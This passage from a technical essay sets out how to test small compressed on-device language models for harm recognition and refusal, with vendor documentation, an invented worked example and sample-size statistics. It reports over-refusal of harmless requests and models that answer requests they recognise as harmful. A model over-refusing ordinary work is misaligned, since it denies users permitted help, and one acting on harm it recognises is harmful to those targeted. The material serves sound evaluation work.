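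Shang and colleagues used distillation to remove bioweapons knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter student model. The teacher was one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained without bioweapons material. The student lost much of its knowledge, and later training on mathematics restored almost none of it.

### The missing experiment

No study seems to have measured a student's recognition of harm separately from its refusals, before and after distillation. The distances that Budathoki and colleagues measured come closest.

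Qwen3 1.7B would be a suitable student, with Qwen3 8B as its teacher. Native speakers would write a set of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, including local insults that the teacher recognizes and the student doesn't. Half of the insults would appear in the training prompts and half would not. Researchers would then train separate copies of the student on

- the teacher's written answers
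- its token probabilities
- its reasoning and answers
- harmless tasks only, with and without the teacher

For each copy, they would measure selectivity, the AUC of the student's own harm judgments, and the AUC of a classifier trained on the student's activations.

If selectivity rises while both AUCs stay the same, the student has learned to act on what it already recognized. If both AUCs rise for the insults used in training, it has learned something about those insults. Testing it on the insults left out of training would show whether that learning generalizes. If refusals rise equally for insults and look-alikes, the student has copied only the wording. Comparing it with the copies trained on harmless tasks would show whether a loss of refusal comes from the teacher or from the extra training alone.

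## What to test before putting a small model on a device

Developers releasing a small model can't wait for researchers to run those experiments, but they can run a cruder version on their own product by checking whether it recognizes the harms its users will face and how it responds. Testing before release matters more for a model on a device than for one on a server, because developers have fewer chances to notice and fix mistakes afterwards.

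### What changes on a device

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can check every message with a large guard model, study the failures and replace the model quickly. It can do little of this when the model runs on a user's device. According to Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note*, which covers a small model for Windows PCs, no prompts or answers go to Microsoft while the model is running. This protects users' privacy, but Microsoft can't see when the model helps with something harmful.

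Makers therefore depend on reports from users and developers, which are skewed toward harmless content that was blocked. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee asks for prompts that the safety filter wrongly blocked, because they help Apple find gaps in its tests. In another thread, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer complains that the filter in iOS 27 blocked a harmless sporting name. Developers have good reason to report such errors, because they break apps, but someone who asked for an insulting message and got it has no reason to complain. Microsoft advises developers to monitor how often the filter blocks something, where privacy law allows, but that count leaves out every harm the filter misses.

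Fixes can also be slow to arrive. Apple (2025) says it addresses newly discovered risks in later versions of its models and may meanwhile add terms to an "overrides list". A slur on the list may trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from generating a custom emoji. Such a list could catch "sinkie" once the word was added, though it might also catch a Singaporean's own joke. A phone that is offline or no longer gets updates keeps the old behavior. Microsoft recommends that developers build in a way to turn Phi Silica off quickly, but this also requires the device to be online.

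A second model that checks the first must compete for memory. Fedorov and colleagues call memory the main bottleneck on many phones, because the operating system may throttle apps that claim large blocks of it. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits needs over 14 GB, more than most flagship phones make available to apps. By 2026, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones could run models of up to about 4 billion weights at 4 bits, which take about 2 GB. On PCs, Windows may temporarily unload Phi Silica when memory runs short.

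Apple's June 2026 announcement of its third generation of models describes a way around part of this limit. One model keeps its 20 billion weights in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so it could in principle store many more rare facts than an ordinary phone model. But it selects which weights to load for each prompt, and only a test can show whether it loads the ones needed to recognize an unusual insult.

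*Could Mobile AI be Exploited?* (Nakka, Dani and Saxena, 2024), an early study, compared models for personal devices with their server counterparts. The on-device models produced more stereotypes, privacy breaches and harmful content. They also answered plainly worded harmful requests without a jailbreak, and no filter blocked them. Smaller size, compression and missing filters could each have contributed to the gap. Apple, Google and Microsoft now describe built-in filters, so the results are a poor guide to their current products.

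### What the makers publish

Apple's 2025 report describes an on-device model with about 3 billion weights, compressed to 2 bits per weight by training it with the rounding in place. Compression lowered its MMLU score from 67.8 to 64.4 and its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple gives no safety scores before or after compression. The small drops in quality are weak evidence that the model stayed safe, because Kadadekar found models whose refusals dropped sharply while their text stayed good.

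The report describes safeguards in more detail. Apple sorts sensitive content into 58 subcategories, in areas such as slurs and hate speech, and trains separate guardrail models on language-specific data. It also filters profanity and unsafe material out of the main model's training text. This could make the model worse at recognizing abuse, as toxicity filters did in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues.

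For its quality tests, Apple had native speakers write prompts in each language, because its raters found translated prompts unnatural. For its multilingual safety tests, it used machine translation and synthetic data, which native speakers then refined. Native speakers can correct awkward wording this way, but they may not add local insults that the data lacks.

In its 2026 announcement, Apple again mentions guardrail models for particular languages and human testers who try to provoke harmful output. Its quality comparisons cover 25 languages. Apple reports "significant progress" on its responsible-AI principles but gives no safety figures, and it doesn't disclose how many bits per weight the new models use. Outsiders can fill in only some of these gaps. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, notes that Apple's license bars reverse engineering, so he studied the larger model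 through its file reads, memory use, power use and answers. Testers who respect the license can't read the model's activations either, so direct questions are their main way to measure harm recognition.

Google's Android Developers Blog (2025) lists several layers of protection for features built on Gemini Nano, Google's model for phones: base model training, safety-focused fine-tuning, classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and safety evaluations. The list doesn't include error rates. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their app's user experience. According to Android Authority, the summarizer works in English, Japanese and Korean, but this doesn't show how well the safeguards work in each language.

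According to Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card*, the company has released no evaluation metrics for the model. The model's filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and none of these categories fits a user about to mix descaler and bleach by mistake.

Developers can adjust how strict the filter is, but they will need to test what it blocks because the instructions in Microsoft's *Content moderation* are contradictory. Content with a severity of 3 falls both in the range the filter always blocks (3 and above) and in the range it allows by default (0 to 3). The page also lists the "high" setting as unavailable, yet its sample code uses it. Microsoft's transparency note warns that performance may vary across languages and advises developers to test in all the supported ones, but it doesn't list them.

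Meta's 2024 paper on its compressed guard model (Fedorov et al.) gives safety results that the newer Apple and Microsoft documents lack. It reports both F1 and the false alarm rate in nine languages.

### Running the test

Testing starts with a list of harms that the app's users are likely to meet. People will paste insults into an app that rewrites messages, and they will ask a household assistant about bleach. A summarizer can do harm by leaving something out. Google's summarizer produces at most three bullet points, according to Android Authority, so testers should check whether the summary keeps a warning from a long article. Phi Silica can handle only about 3,500 tokens and may cut off longer text, so the warning might never reach the model. Sabadin and colleagues recommend including harms that involve no telltale words, such as a friendly offer of money, and text that mixes languages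 or scripts.

Native speakers then write the cases and give each harmful one a harmless counterpart that shares as many words as possible. The counterpart to the "sinkie" message could be a Singaporean's request for a joke about "us sinkies". The counterpart to the question about a toilet with bleach in it could be the same question about a toilet with only water in it. Translated cases are not enough, because they test how well the model handles translations rather than the way people speak. Sabadin and colleagues also want testers to record who labeled the cases, how those people relate to the community and how they settled disagreements. Testers should keep the cases out of the training data and refresh them regularly, because harmful vocabulary changes quickly.

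Testers should run the test cases on the exact compressed file that users will receive. Two files with about 4 bits per weight can differ in important ways, depending on how they were compressed. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* compares two GGUF formats, only one of which uses sample texts to decide which weights matter most. Meta compressed Llama 3.2 1B and 3B in two ways, one that applied rounding during training and one that applied it afterward. Quality scores can't show which file is safer. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two measures rose together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others.

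A developer with many compressed versions of a model can decide which to test first by looking at how their refusals have changed. Kadadekar combined four features, including the variety of opening phrases and the length of refusals, into an index. The index flagged all ten versions that had lost many refusals while their text quality held up fairly well, and it rated 23 of the 45 versions as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the index on those same versions, so it may miss dangerous ones made from other models.

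The rest of the test setup, including the chat template, filter settings and hardware, should match the finished app. Phi Silica can compress long prompts only on PCs with a suitable AI chip, so a detail in a prompt may be lost on some PCs but not others. Developers should also test again after updates. Apple lets them train adapters, small add-ons that teach its model new skills, but each adapter works with only one version of the model.

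For every case, testers first record what the app does. They then ask the model in a new conversation whether the same request could cause harm, so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. They need to ask this about the harmless counterparts too. They should also record whether the model or the filter stopped a request. According to the employee's forum reply, Apple's model may refuse even after a developer has turned the guardrails off. A filter that checks prompts may also block the question about harm, and testers shouldn't count that as the model failing to recognize harm.

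When the user is the one in danger, testers should look for a clear warning and count a plain refusal as a failure.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a messaging assistant on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless counterparts. (All the numbers are invented.) The assistant answers 60 of the harmful requests, and when asked whether those 60 are harmful, it labels 45 of them as harmful. The table shows the full results.

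| Request and response | Called harmful when asked | Called harmless when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | 45 | 15 |
| Harmful, refused | 126 | 14 |
| Harmless, answered | 20 | 150 |
| Harmless, refused | 20 | 10 |

The assistant refuses 70% of the harmful requests and 15% of the harmless ones, so its selectivity is 55 percentage points. Three quarters of its harmful answers are to requests it can identify as harmful, which suggests that its harmful answers come mostly from failing to act on what it recognizes.

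That conclusion depends on the harmless cases. The assistant calls only 40 of the 200 harmless requests harmful, so its judgments are informative. If it had called 150 of them harmful, the 45 would be weak evidence, because an assistant that calls three quarters of all requests harmful would reach about the same number without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The table also shows how much the developer could gain by making the assistant act on its judgments. If the assistant refused exactly the requests it calls harmful, it would refuse 171 harmful requests instead of 140, and 40 harmless ones instead of 30. Its selectivity would rise from 55 to 65.5 points. Raising it much further would require the assistant to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

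These figures are imprecise because the samples are small. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful requests answered runs from about 24% to 37%. The three-quarters figure is based on only 60 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The assistant probably lacks the knowledge to recognize the harm in the 15 harmful requests that it answered and labeled harmless. More refusal training won't help much with these requests unless it also teaches the model why they are harmful. The developer can add training examples from native speakers or, if the phone has enough spare memory, add a guard trained to recognize these particular harms. An ordinary guard may lack the same knowledge, as the prescription tests showed. A larger model may have more of it, but extra size barely helped the Qwen guards detect implicit hate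 in Arabic and romanized Hindi.

If none of that is practical, the developer can narrow the task. Apple says its 3-billion-weight model is not meant to be a chatbot for general world knowledge, and it lets developers restrict the model's output to a fixed format. The developer whose app had trouble with a sporting name asks whether the model could output only a player's ID number, leaving the app to fill in the name. A messaging assistant could offer prewritten welcome messages to choose from, so the user couldn't add an insult.

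For the 45 requests that the assistant recognized as harmful but answered, the fix is to change how it refuses. A developer who controls the weights can train the model to decline such requests, and include similar harmless requests in the training so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. A developer who can't change the weights may be able to tighten the filter or instruct the model to check each text before working on it. That instruction greatly reduced harmful translations in the experiment by Chu and colleagues, but they didn't test it on harmless texts.

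Before retraining anything, the developer should run the same cases on the uncompressed model. If that model answers only 20 of the 200 harmful requests, compression probably caused most of the failures, and switching to another compressed format may be the easiest fix.

In the 14 cases where the assistant refused a request but called it harmless, it may only have reacted to an alarming word or misunderstood the request, so these apparent successes may not be reliable. Testers can reword the requests to see whether the assistant still refuses.

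The 30 refusals of harmless requests also fall into two groups. In 20 cases, the assistant misclassified the request as harmful, so it needs better examples of harmless use. In the other 10, it classified the request correctly but still refused, which suggests a problem with the filter or an overcautious refusal habit. Loosening a cutoff would prevent some of these refusals, but it may also let through more abuse aimed at the same community. Sabadin and colleagues therefore don't consider a fix for either false alarms or missed harms finished until someone has measured its effect on the other.

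### How many cases, and how large a gap

A developer who supports several languages will want to know whether the assistant performs worse in one of them. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, testing about 200 cases per language gives an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per language. Halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

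These numbers apply to each comparison separately. An app with five languages and two kinds of harm needs 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases for each combination, or 4,000 in total, to detect 10-point shortfalls. The cases must also be independent. In the hate-speech test by Sabadin and colleagues, cases shared sentence templates, which made the gaps expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as they would have been with independent cases. By the square-root rule, the roughly 140 implicit-hate statements in each language gave only as much precision as about 50 independent ones.

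Some gap between the best and worst languages will appear even when the assistant serves them all equally. Suppose it has a true error rate of 10% in ten languages, and testers try 100 cases in each. They should see about 10 errors per language, but the count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3 errors, or 3 percentage points

One language might show 6 errors and another 15. The highest and lowest of ten roughly normal results are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected gap is about 9.2 points, and Sabadin and colleagues found the same figure by simulation. The table shows more of their results, in percentage points, for a true error rate of 10% in every language.

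| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Testing more languages widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores because each language adds another chance of an unusually good or bad result. With 25 languages, as in Apple's quality comparisons, and 100 cases in each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points.

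To check whether chance could explain the gap, Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages thousands of times, keeping cases from the same template together. Testers can then compare the real gap with the gaps the shuffles produce. A bootstrap confidence interval, which comes from resampling the results many times and recalculating the gap each time, is common but doesn't work here. In the team's simulations, 95% intervals contained a true 10-point gap only 64% to 76% of the time.

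Comparing a gap between languages with the gap expected by chance helps a developer decide whether it needs fixing. Across ten languages, excluding romanized Hindi, the small Qwen guard's rates of flagging harmless statements differed by 9.9 percentage points between the best and worst languages, less than the 11.6 expected by chance. With romanized Hindi included, its rates of missing implicit hate differed by 57.1 points, compared with 22.7 expected by chance. A developer could ignore the gap in false alarms among the ten languages, but would need to fix the missed hate before offering the guard to people who write Hindi in Latin letters.
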